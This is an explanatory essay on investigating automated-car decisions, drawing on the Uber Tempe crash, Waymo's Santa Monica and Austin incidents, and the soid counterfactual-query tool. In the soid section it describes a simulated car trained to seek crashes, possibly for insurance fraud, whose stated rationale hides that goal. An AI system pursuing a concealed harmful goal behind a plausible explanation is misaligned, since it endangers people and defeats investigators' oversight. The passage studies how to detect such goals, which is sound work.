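On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an automated driving system that was still in development. Its employee Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

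The engineers made the choice between harms in this case when they decided how readily the car should brake hard for something that might be nothing.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates crashes to prevent future ones and does not assign blame, had a very full record to work from. Uber gave it the driving system's data for the whole trip, a playback of what the sensors had detected, and video of the road and of Vasquez. The system had reported no faults. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its more technical *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstruct how the software interpreted Herzberg's movements from the moment it detected her.

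### The last 5.6 seconds

Radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead of the car. Every later classification came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classed unknown objects as "other".

| Seconds to impact | Classification | Predicted path | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | No avoiding action |
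| 5.2 | Other | Standing still, outside the car's path | No avoiding action |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path | No avoiding action |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving with traffic in the lane to the left | No avoiding action |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and moving in the left lane | No avoiding action |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path | No avoiding action |
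| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving with traffic in the lane to the left | No avoiding action |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path | Steer round the object on its right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Suppress braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sound an alert and slow down gradually |

Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had already slowed by a few miles per hour for a right turn at the next junction. Someone who saw only the speed trace could easily have concluded that the car was braking for Herzberg.

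The software predicted an object's path from a goal and a tracking history. The goal depended on the object's class, so a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally expected to continue along that lane. The tracking history was the list of places where the system had already detected the object. The software needed this history because an object's speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position.

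Whenever the classification changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. With only one position, it predicted that she would stay where she was. If the class then held for a moment, the software applied the goal for that class and predicted that she would travel up the left lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's lane. She was walking from left to right and, judging by the lane widths, covered roughly nine metres in those 5.6 seconds. Together, the discarded positions would have formed a line leading in front of the car.

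At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated the object as stationary and planned to pass it on the right, the side Herzberg was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds, her movement had made that plan impossible.

The lost history is only part of the explanation. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software continuously classified Herzberg as a bicycle, which gave it about a second to build up a new history. It still predicted that she would ride up the left lane. This suggests that the goal the software assigned to her also mattered. It could not assign anyone the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, even people it had correctly identified as pedestrians. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

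### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation where preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The system gave the operator no signal that the second had begun.

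If the hazard remained after that second, the system calculated whether braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed the system to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

Whether a collision counted as avoidable depended partly on the limits. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 metres per second squared) on that road. If it had braked at that rate immediately, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, which leaves almost no room for any delay in the brakes.

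At Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph. That figure assumes immediate full braking, but Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach. With both limits in force, the car would probably still have hit her at 30 mph or more. These rough calculations ignore her own movement. Removing only the one-second pause and the rule against softening a crash would therefore have helped less than it might seem. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and the rule, and also allowed braking to build up four times as fast.

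The 1.2-second figure comes from the final report. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, which warned that investigators might correct its contents, gave 1.3 seconds. The account of Uber's reasons changed more. The safety trade magazine ISHN reported in *Self-driving Uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision* that Uber had told the NTSB it did not enable emergency braking under computer control because it wanted to reduce erratic behaviour. Fortune (2018) presented this as Uber's reason for disabling the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

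By its final report, the NTSB had separated the two decisions. Uber said it added the one-second pause because it feared false alarms. Volvo's system was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes couldn't rank commands from two systems. Those reasons came from the companies, since the log recorded only what the systems did.

The log shows that the sensors detected Herzberg in good time, that the software kept changing its classification of her, and that the software held off braking for most of the time left after it recognised the emergency. Together with the design rules, the log explains why the car did not brake, but it does not show whether those rules were acceptable.

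### False alarms and missed emergencies

Uber's engineers had reason to worry about false alarms. A car that brakes violently for a plastic bag can injure its occupants or cause the driver behind to run into it. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, 25 were collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB did not say that false alarms had caused any of them.

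Uber's solution was to accept that the car would respond late to some real emergencies in exchange for fewer pointless hard stops. A justification would have to compare the harm on each side. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, M the extra harm expected when the car delays braking in a real emergency, and F the harm expected from a hard stop for nothing. Immediate braking does less harm overall when

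p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

Suppose, with invented figures, that one needless hard stop in 10,000 seriously injures someone, and that delayed braking seriously injures someone in one real emergency out of five. Immediate braking is then better if more than about one alarm in 2,000 is real. If an alert operator would prevent 99 out of 100 of the injuries from delay by taking over during the pause, immediate braking is better only if more than about one alarm in 21 is real.

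The case for the pause therefore depended heavily on the operator. Uber called her its main safeguard in an emergency, but it gave her no alert when the pause began. According to the NTSB, research consistently finds that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode.

Fear of false alarms is also a weaker reason for the rule against braking only to make a crash less severe. By the time that rule applied, the system had already spent a second checking whether the hazard was real. The NTSB records no separate reason from Uber for this rule. The agency accepted that a brief pause "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a developing system, since such systems make errors. It was more critical of combining the pause with this rule, and found that not braking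 hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Uber later told investigators that false alarms had not increased after it removed the pause. This is only weak evidence against the original trade-off, because by then the cars were driving no faster than 25 mph and much of their software had changed. To judge the decision as it stood in March 2018, one would need to know what the engineers had measured and which alternatives they had considered.

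### How the NTSB judged the company

The investigation of Vasquez shows how well records can test a person's account. She told the NTSB that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet that displayed driving-system information. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. Video showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times in the last three minutes, and police obtained records showing that a television programme had been streaming to her account throughout the trip. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

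Investigators also worked out what an attentive operator could have done. They visited the road at night, examined the lines of sight and used the results of braking tests. They concluded that she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

The NTSB had to look at Uber itself to find out why nobody had stopped Vasquez from watching television at work. Uber's cars already had cameras pointing at their operators, and the company banned operators from using phones. But supervisors said in interviews that they rarely watched the recordings, and Uber kept no count of its spot checks. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

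Test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events. In autumn 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It told the NTSB that this let it run more cars and that a new tablet had made note-taking easier. The change removed a colleague who might have noticed Herzberg or told Vasquez to put her phone away.

According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's testing group had a technical team for system safety, but no separate division or manager for operational safety and no formal safety plan. The group relied on the company's list of values, which included "We make bold bets." Its policy required drug tests before employment and after crashes, but Vasquez never took one.

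Perhaps the most damaging evidence is that Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, using motorised dummies for practice, but its software did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing outside crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such people on the road, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. It is therefore hard to excuse the omission by saying that no careful team would have anticipated such crossings.

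The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, wrote in an added statement that he would not call the crash an accident because everything about it had been predictable "except for the exact time and place".

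It made six recommendations:

- Two asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments.
- Two asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit.
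- One asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.
- One asked Uber to finish setting up its safety management system.

All six concern how people decide that a car is fit to test, and none asks for a more detailed log.

### What a fuller log would have added

An engineer might object that the log recorded too little. If it had included every internal value and the reason for every rule, investigators might not have needed interviews and company files.

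More detail would have helped with some questions. The log left unclear whether the car began its gradual slowdown before Vasquez took the wheel, and why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB blames the lack of a crosswalk in one passage, but elsewhere it says the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, without assigning them a goal. The bicycle may have caused the misclassification. The classifier's scores for each class, or a rerun with the bicycle removed, might have settled this, but the NTSB describes neither.

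Investigators did have results from some reruns of the crash. Uber ran the sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But that version kept the tracking history, allowed for people crossing anywhere and included other changes, so it is impossible to tell from the test which change produced the result. Volvo simulated its own braking system with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

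Even a complete log of those 5.6 seconds would not have justified the braking rule. It would have contained the limit of 7 metres per second squared only as a number. Engineers could have attached a note that the pause existed to prevent false alarms, but Uber told the NTSB that anyway. The note would not have shown how common false alarms were, or whether anyone had compared them with the danger to a pedestrian.

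Records from the other trips on that route would have been more useful. Investigators could have used them to count the alarms, check how many were real and find out how often operators took over during the pause. That would have given a figure for p in the calculation above, though somebody would still have had to decide how to weigh a likely minor injury to a passenger against a small chance of killing a pedestrian. A longer driving log also wouldn't have revealed that supervisors seldom watched the videos, which the NTSB learned by asking them.

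### The prosecutions and the division of blame

Prosecutors never charged Uber. In March 2019, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County, who had reviewed the case for the local prosecutor, announced that she saw no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

The case against Vasquez lasted much longer. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the reduced charge of endangerment (Shepardson, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). The judge accepted the agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). The offence was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (Arizona State Law Journal website,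 *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* also questions whether it is reasonable to expect anybody in her position to respond instantly. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to divide responsibility between her and the people who wrote the braking rule.

Experiments suggest how a jury might have divided the blame. In "Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes" (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people to read invented cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of each car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers warned that if juries react the same way,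 court cases may put too little pressure on companies to fix faulty systems.

Tempe resembles the second kind of case, since the car failed to respond to Herzberg and Vasquez failed to correct it. The different outcomes for Vasquez and Uber do not prove that prosecutors shared this bias. Vasquez had been watching a television programme, which Arizona law forbids while driving. There was no federal safety standard for when an automated car had to brake, and Arizona set no requirements of its own for test cars with an operator on board.

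## Santa Monica, 2026, and the comparison with a modelled human driver

On 23 January 2026, a driverless car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She survived with minor injuries. The car was operated by Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, which published a defence of the car's driving five days later. Federal investigators had used the car's log to work out what it did in the Tempe crash, but in Santa Monica the company gave its own verdict before any investigator had reported.

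According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo car let a passenger out in front of an elementary school at about 8.30 in the morning, turned left and drove north empty. Five vehicles were queuing at the junction in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its right headlight. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph stretch of the school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

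Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* adds that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph, which makes a great difference to a child who is hit.

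The NTSB has confirmed the 17 mph but not the speed at impact or when the car began to brake. The car came to rest almost immediately after the collision, which fits a low impact speed, but the 6 mph figure comes from Waymo. The NTSB released its facts on 3 March and warned that they might change. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a separate investigation on 28 January. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early November 2026.

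### How the modelled driver works

Waymo presented its model of an attentive driver in 2022 and called it NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The simulated driver is sober and never glances at a phone, which makes it a stricter standard than the average motorist.

The model's main component predicts when a person would start to react. Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo argued in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* that reaction time depends on how the situation develops, whereas crash analysts have often assumed a fixed time from the moment a hazard appears. A driver expects, for example, that the lane ahead will stay clear, and reacts once what she sees contradicts that expectation strongly enough. This happens almost at once if a child darts out, but takes longer if the car in front slows gently, because the evidence builds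 up gradually. The researchers fitted a simple version of this idea to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. Once the simulated driver has reacted, the model applies an evasive manoeuvre based on human behaviour and calculates whether the vehicle still hits anything, and how fast.

The comparison replaces the driver with a modelled human and keeps the rest of the scene the same. In Santa Monica, the "same situation" presumably included the girl's path, the Suburban's position and the approach speed of 17 mph, although Waymo's post doesn't list the model's inputs.

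Waymo had also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes. In 2021, John Scanlon and colleagues at the company simulated 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers one at a time with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% and made another 10% less severe. A follow-up in 2022 compared the software with the attentive-driver model in reconstructed crashes where somebody else had made the first mistake. The modelled human avoided 62.5% of those crashes and the software 75%. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 84% with the modelled human and by 93% with the software.

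Waymo's own staff ran both studies on a small set of crashes from one city, and the software outperformed the modelled human by one crash in eight. The studies are decent evidence that the software responds to emergencies at least as well as an attentive person, but much weaker evidence for a figure of 14 mph on one street in Santa Monica.

The modelled human's impact speed of 14 mph depends heavily on when braking starts. As an illustration, if the car and the human both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6, and the human needs about 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14. The human therefore starts braking two metres later, which is roughly a quarter of a second at 17 mph. If the human had reacted a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would have been below 12 mph. People's reaction times vary by much more than that, so a range of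 impact speeds would have been more informative than a single number.

### What two miles per hour might have changed

A car that brakes at a steady rate loses the same amount of squared speed over every metre. If it starts at speed v₀ and brakes at rate a over a distance d, its speed v at the end is given by

v² = v₀² − 2ad.

The following calculation is only an illustration, since it uses Waymo's two speeds and nothing else about the street. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the squared speed by 17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253. A car that starts at 15 mph has a squared speed of only 15² = 225, so the same braking over the same distance would stop it before it reached the girl. The same is true of any car that starts below about 15.9 mph.

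The calculation leaves out the distance a car covers before its brakes take effect. A slower car uses less road in that time and has more left for braking, so including the reaction distance would increase the slower car's advantage.

It also leaves out the girl's movement, which could matter more. She came from the car's left, and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed in front of it. A car that arrived a moment later might have missed her. But a slower car would have been somewhere else on the street when she set off, and she might have stepped out right in front of it. Nobody can settle this without knowing how far she was from the car when she first became visible, and neither the NTSB nor Waymo has published that distance.

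Reaction distance matters even more for the modelled human, who reacts later. With an invented reaction time of 0.8 seconds and the same braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, a driver who started at 17 mph and hit the girl at 14 mph must have first seen her about 7.2 metres ahead. If the driver had seen her at that distance while travelling at 14 mph, the car would have hit her at about 4 mph. At 13 mph, it would have stopped in time. On these figures, a human approaching at 14 mph instead of 17 would have hit her at a slightly lower speed than the software did, despite reacting later.

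Waymo's comparison starts both the car and the modelled human driver at 17 mph, so it cannot justify that speed. It addresses why the car hit the girl at 6 mph rather than 14. Her parents might well ask why the car was passing a queue of cars outside a school at 17 mph rather than 12, and an answer to that would have to defend the approach speed.

### Appropriate caution

According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation, the agency aims to find out whether the Waymo car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. The notice lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. The investigation also covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

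The notice says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, which had video from the school and from the car, says the SUV was waiting in a queue. Double-parked cars outside a school are a strong sign that children are getting out, and a queue at a stop sign is a weaker one. Still, at half past eight on a school morning, a careful driver would probably expect some parents in the queue to let their children out.

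In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, said that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the need for a panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off or taking another route. (UN vehicle rules use a similar standard, the "competent and careful" driver.) As a comparison, he said that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but a much worse safety record.

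Waymo has a reasonable case too. The car was travelling 8 mph below the limit when it hit her, and no driver could have seen through the Suburban. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that police said the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, who directs a research programme on automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, pointed out that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many people who drive through school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt her more. The arithmetic supports him, since with the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at 25 mph would have hit her at about 19 mph.

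However, a posted limit is a maximum, and California law also forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions. The limit on this street rose from 15 to 25 mph at a line on the road, but the queue of parents' cars continued past that line.

It is also not known why the car was doing 17 mph. It may have been speeding up towards 25 after leaving the 15 mph zone. Getting from 15 to 17 in the nine metres or so before it braked would have needed only gentle acceleration, so the car could have obeyed both limits. It may instead have been doing 17 already inside the 15 mph zone, which would have been a breach. Or the software may have held the car well below 25 because of the children and the queue, in which case Waymo could fairly say that it had been cautious, if not cautious enough. A single speed reading fits all three explanations, but investigators could distinguish them with the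 speed record for the previous few seconds, the planner's next target speeds, and a rerun of the same drive with the queue and the children removed.

NHTSA has requested much of this material. It asked Waymo for video from 30 seconds before the contact, synchronised with the car's planned paths, its speed and the movements it predicted for other people. It also asked Waymo to explain briefly the decision-making that led to the collision, and to say how it sets speeds in school zones and how its cars recognise children and groups of children. The 30 seconds would probably cover the left turn and the whole approach to the queue, whereas Waymo's public account starts when the girl emerges. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes NHTSA's questions but leaves the answers blank. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, partly to show what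 the girl was doing before she came out from behind the SUV.

It would be unfair to condemn the car just because a slower one might have stopped. Almost any collision looks avoidable at a low enough speed, and a car that always drove that slowly would be useless. Any judgement of the car should therefore consider the delay from driving slower, which was small here. Driving 100 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about five and a half seconds longer, and the car had no passenger to delay, though there may have been drivers behind it. Waymo would have to weigh that delay against the chance of a child stepping out on that stretch at that hour. It could estimate the chance from its fleet's records, and NHTSA has asked how many times each car has driven through a school zone.

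A justification therefore has to cover the choices that led into the emergency as well as the response to it. The American rule on sudden emergencies also takes earlier choices into account, since it helps only a driver who did not create the danger. But a justification can't cover everything that came before the collision. A sensible limit is to include an earlier choice if someone could have foreseen the danger at the time and a practical alternative would have made the outcome less likely or less severe. The speed past the queue clearly qualifies. The route is more doubtful, because the car had just delivered a passenger to the school and had to leave by some street. Judging this collision doesn't require deciding whether Santa Monica should have robotaxis at all.

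### A false answer in Austin

Eleven days before the Santa Monica collision, another empty Waymo car made the dangerous choice to pass a stopped school bus, even though it had plenty of time. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how the bus had stopped to pick up pupils on a wide, undivided road in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop and wait. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

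The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan. After one more car had gone by, the worker replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The causal trace is short enough for anyone to read. The worker's answer was very probably the operative reason, and engineers could check this by replaying the scene with the answer "Yes" to see whether the car stays where it is. But the answer was false, so the car was misinformed, as Othello was, although nothing suggests that the worker meant to mislead it.

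If the software had written "Proceeded because remote assistance confirmed that the bus had no active signals," its explanation would have been faithful, because it would have given the reason the car proceeded. But someone judging whether the car acted acceptably has to check that statement against what happened on the street, which the cameras on the bus made possible in this case.

Waymo can't justify the manoeuvre just by pointing to the worker's answer, because it designed the system so that a single "No" from Michigan could send the car forward. A justification would also need to show what the worker could see, how long the worker had to look, and how often such answers are wrong. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker said no. A wrong "No" was also much more serious than a wrong "Yes", because it sent the car past children who were boarding, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only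 have kept an empty car waiting until the bus moved off. There was no emergency, so Waymo could have required a second check before the car acted on a "No".

Here, too, Waymo compared itself with human drivers. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the company was confident of performing better than people around school buses. He said human drivers in Austin had been illegally passing school buses more than 10,000 times a year, against at least two dozen violations by Waymo's cars. Those totals prove little unless we know how often each group met a stopped bus. Five human drivers also broke the law by passing this bus. If a company can choose its human benchmark after the event, it can usually find one that makes its machine look good. In Santa Monica, Waymo measured its car against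 an ideally attentive person, and in Austin against ordinary motorists, many of whom ignore stop arms.

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It said it had updated the software on all the affected cars by mid-November 2025, two months before this incident, and it issued a formal recall in December. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the violations had come after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the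 NTSB is also examining a case from 25 March. NHTSA now has to find out what caused the later violations. If remote workers' wrong answers caused some of them, changing the driving software alone might not have prevented those.

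## Questioning the decision software itself

To find out why the Waymo car was doing 17 mph past the school, or why Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, someone would have to run the software again with one fact changed. Each rerun tests only one altered scene, so an investigator who asks whether a car would have stopped for a pedestrian anywhere on a ten-metre stretch of road could run hundreds of scenes and still miss a position where it would not have stopped.

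*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called soid that can cover all those scenes at once. It translates the program that makes the car's decisions into logic, then proves what the program would do under conditions the investigator sets. The researchers compare this to cross-examining a witness, since the investigator reads each answer before choosing the next question. Proving before release that driving software always behaves correctly is usually impractical, because the calculation is too large and people disagree about what correct behaviour is. After a crash the task is smaller, since only scenes resembling the crash matter.

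### From a log to a question

The investigator first picks the moment in the log when the car made the decision that mattered, and writes each recorded value as an equation. Part of the log in the paper's example becomes

`agent1_pos_x = 1.376 ∧ … ∧ agent1_signal = RIGHT`

where ∧ means "and". Agent 1 is another car. The number is its position along one axis, and RIGHT means that the software had registered a right turn signal.

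Next, soid runs the program with symbols in place of fixed inputs, a technique called symbolic execution. Take an invented program for a car waiting at a junction. The car enters if the other car is signalling right or is more than 20 metres away, and otherwise it waits. Write s for the signal, g for the gap in metres and m for the decision, with m = 1 for entering and m = 0 for waiting. Symbolic execution follows every route through the program and records the conditions for each:

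- s = RIGHT, and m = 1
- s ≠ RIGHT, g > 20, and m = 1
- s ≠ RIGHT, g ≤ 20, and m = 0

The three lines, joined by "or", make one formula, Π, which describes everything this program can do. For a real program, soid keeps the formula manageable by leaving out routes that cannot arise in the scenes under investigation.

The investigator then changes the facts. If the log gives s = RIGHT and g = 12, she can replace RIGHT with STRAIGHT or relax the value to allow any signal. A relaxed value defines a family of scenes. soid removes the actual scene from this family so that the answer depends only on the alternatives.

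Finally, soid passes everything to an SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that works out whether any values can meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions together. The investigator can ask two kinds of question about the family. "Might the car have waited?" means that it waits in at least one of the scenes, and "would the car have waited?" means that it waits in all of them. The formula for a "would" question is

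(φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β

Here φ describes the family of scenes, F describes the actual scene, ¬ means "not", and β is the behaviour in question. The formula means that whenever a scene belongs to the family but is not the actual one, and the program runs as written, the car does β. The answer is yes if no values make the formula false. For a "might" question, the answer is yes if some set of values makes φ, ¬F, Π and β all true.

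In the invented program, if the gap stays at 12 metres and the investigator allows any signal, the car waits under every signal except RIGHT, so both answers are yes. If she also allows any gap from 10 to 30 metres, the car might have waited, but it would not have done so in every case. The solver returns a counterexample, such as a car 25 metres away that is not signalling, and she can base her next question on it.

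Relaxing several facts together also handles cases where two causes were each sufficient. If the log had shown a gap of 25 metres, the car would still have entered whether she changed only the signal or shortened only the gap. A family of scenes that relaxes both facts includes those in which the car waits.

soid's answers are only about decisions. It has no model of how other drivers would react, so it can prove that the car would have decided to wait, but not that nobody would then have been hurt. The investigator also doesn't have to explain how the altered scene could have come about. Judson and colleagues let her "wave a magic wand" to change the chosen moment and leave the earlier history as it was.

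### Three cars and one crash

In the paper's main example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where another car has the right of way. The other car appears to be signalling a right turn, so the self-driving car enters. But the other car goes straight, and the self-driving car hits its side.

The crash takes place in a simulator. Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the self-driving car by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour to earn more points. The reasonable car gained points for speed but lost many for crashing. The impatient car also gained points for speed but lost none for crashing. The third car earned 500 points for crashing and only 50 for finishing its trip, and the researchers suggest that someone might want such a car for insurance fraud. All three enter the junction and crash.

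The reasonable car and the crash-seeking car could also give the same stated rationale, that going straight would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. The difference is in the goal, which that sentence leaves unnamed. Two counterfactual questions separate the three cars:

| Car | Could a different turn signal have led it to wait? | If it had arrived first, and the other car was not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
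|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Crash-seeking | No | Yes |

The reasonable car went partly because of the other car's signal, and would have stayed put if the signal had been different. The impatient car and the crash-seeking car both go whatever the signal, except that when the crash-seeking car arrives first and has a clear path, it waits for the other car to drive in front of it.

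The table covers three of the four possible pairs of answers to the two questions. A yes to both might mean only that the car is overly cautious. A no followed by a yes doesn't prove an intent to crash either, since a car with faulty right-of-way rules might also wait when it should go. The investigator would need to ask further questions, such as whether the car waits at an empty junction. Judson and colleagues claim only that a pattern of answers is consistent with a purpose, which puts them on the functionalist side of the dispute over machine reasons.

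The answers in that table are the ones the researchers expected from the three kinds of car. Their benchmarks used slightly different queries, with times averaged over ten runs on a workstation:

| Query | Reasonable | Impatient | Crash-seeking | Routes through the program | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car enter? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | About 4 seconds |
| With any turn signal, might it have waited? | Yes | No | No | 3 | About 8 seconds |
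| The same, with a third car nearby | Yes | No | No | 3 | About 16 seconds |
| With any turn signal and the other car anywhere in a range of positions, might it have waited? | Yes | No | Yes | 19 | 2 to 5 minutes |

The second and fourth queries together distinguish the three cars. But the fourth is broader than the question about arriving first, and the reasonable car also waits in some of the scenes it covers. Someone therefore has to look at the scene the solver returned before a yes to the fourth query counts as evidence that a car was lying in wait.

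When the researchers asked instead whether the car would always have entered, the answers took roughly as long. Letting one position vary over a range of decimal values multiplied the time by about 20 or 30. Judson and colleagues concede that this may be a significant limitation in practice. A real car's software handles thousands of such values.

soid examines the whole program as it runs, including the ordinary code around a trained model. In a second test, the researchers built a program that estimates a patient's health risk from body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The trained model was sound, but the program received pounds and inches and never converted them. Someone who weighs 100 kg and is 1.75 metres tall has an index of about 33, and the faulty program would calculate about 0.05. It classed a high-risk patient as low-risk. soid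 took about four seconds to establish that some other weight would have changed the result. In Tempe, too, a test of the classifier alone would have missed an important fault, because the software around it threw away Herzberg's earlier positions whenever her classification changed.

The method can also help divide responsibility between machines. In another of the paper's examples, a truck hides a pedestrian from a self-driving car, and a roadside system wrongly warns the car of a cyclist. The investigator asks whether the warning led the car to brake, and whether a correct warning would have led it to brake harder. If both answers are yes, much of the fault lies with the roadside system. If both are no, the car is at fault, because the warning hardly affected its braking.

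### Whether the car can lie

Judson and colleagues write that "while the human can lie, the car cannot", and that the answers are certain to be accurate and comprehensive. They are right in one important respect, because soid's solver derives its answer from the program's code, so nobody has to trust a stated rationale. But the answer also depends on a log, a copy of the program and a question, all of which people supply.

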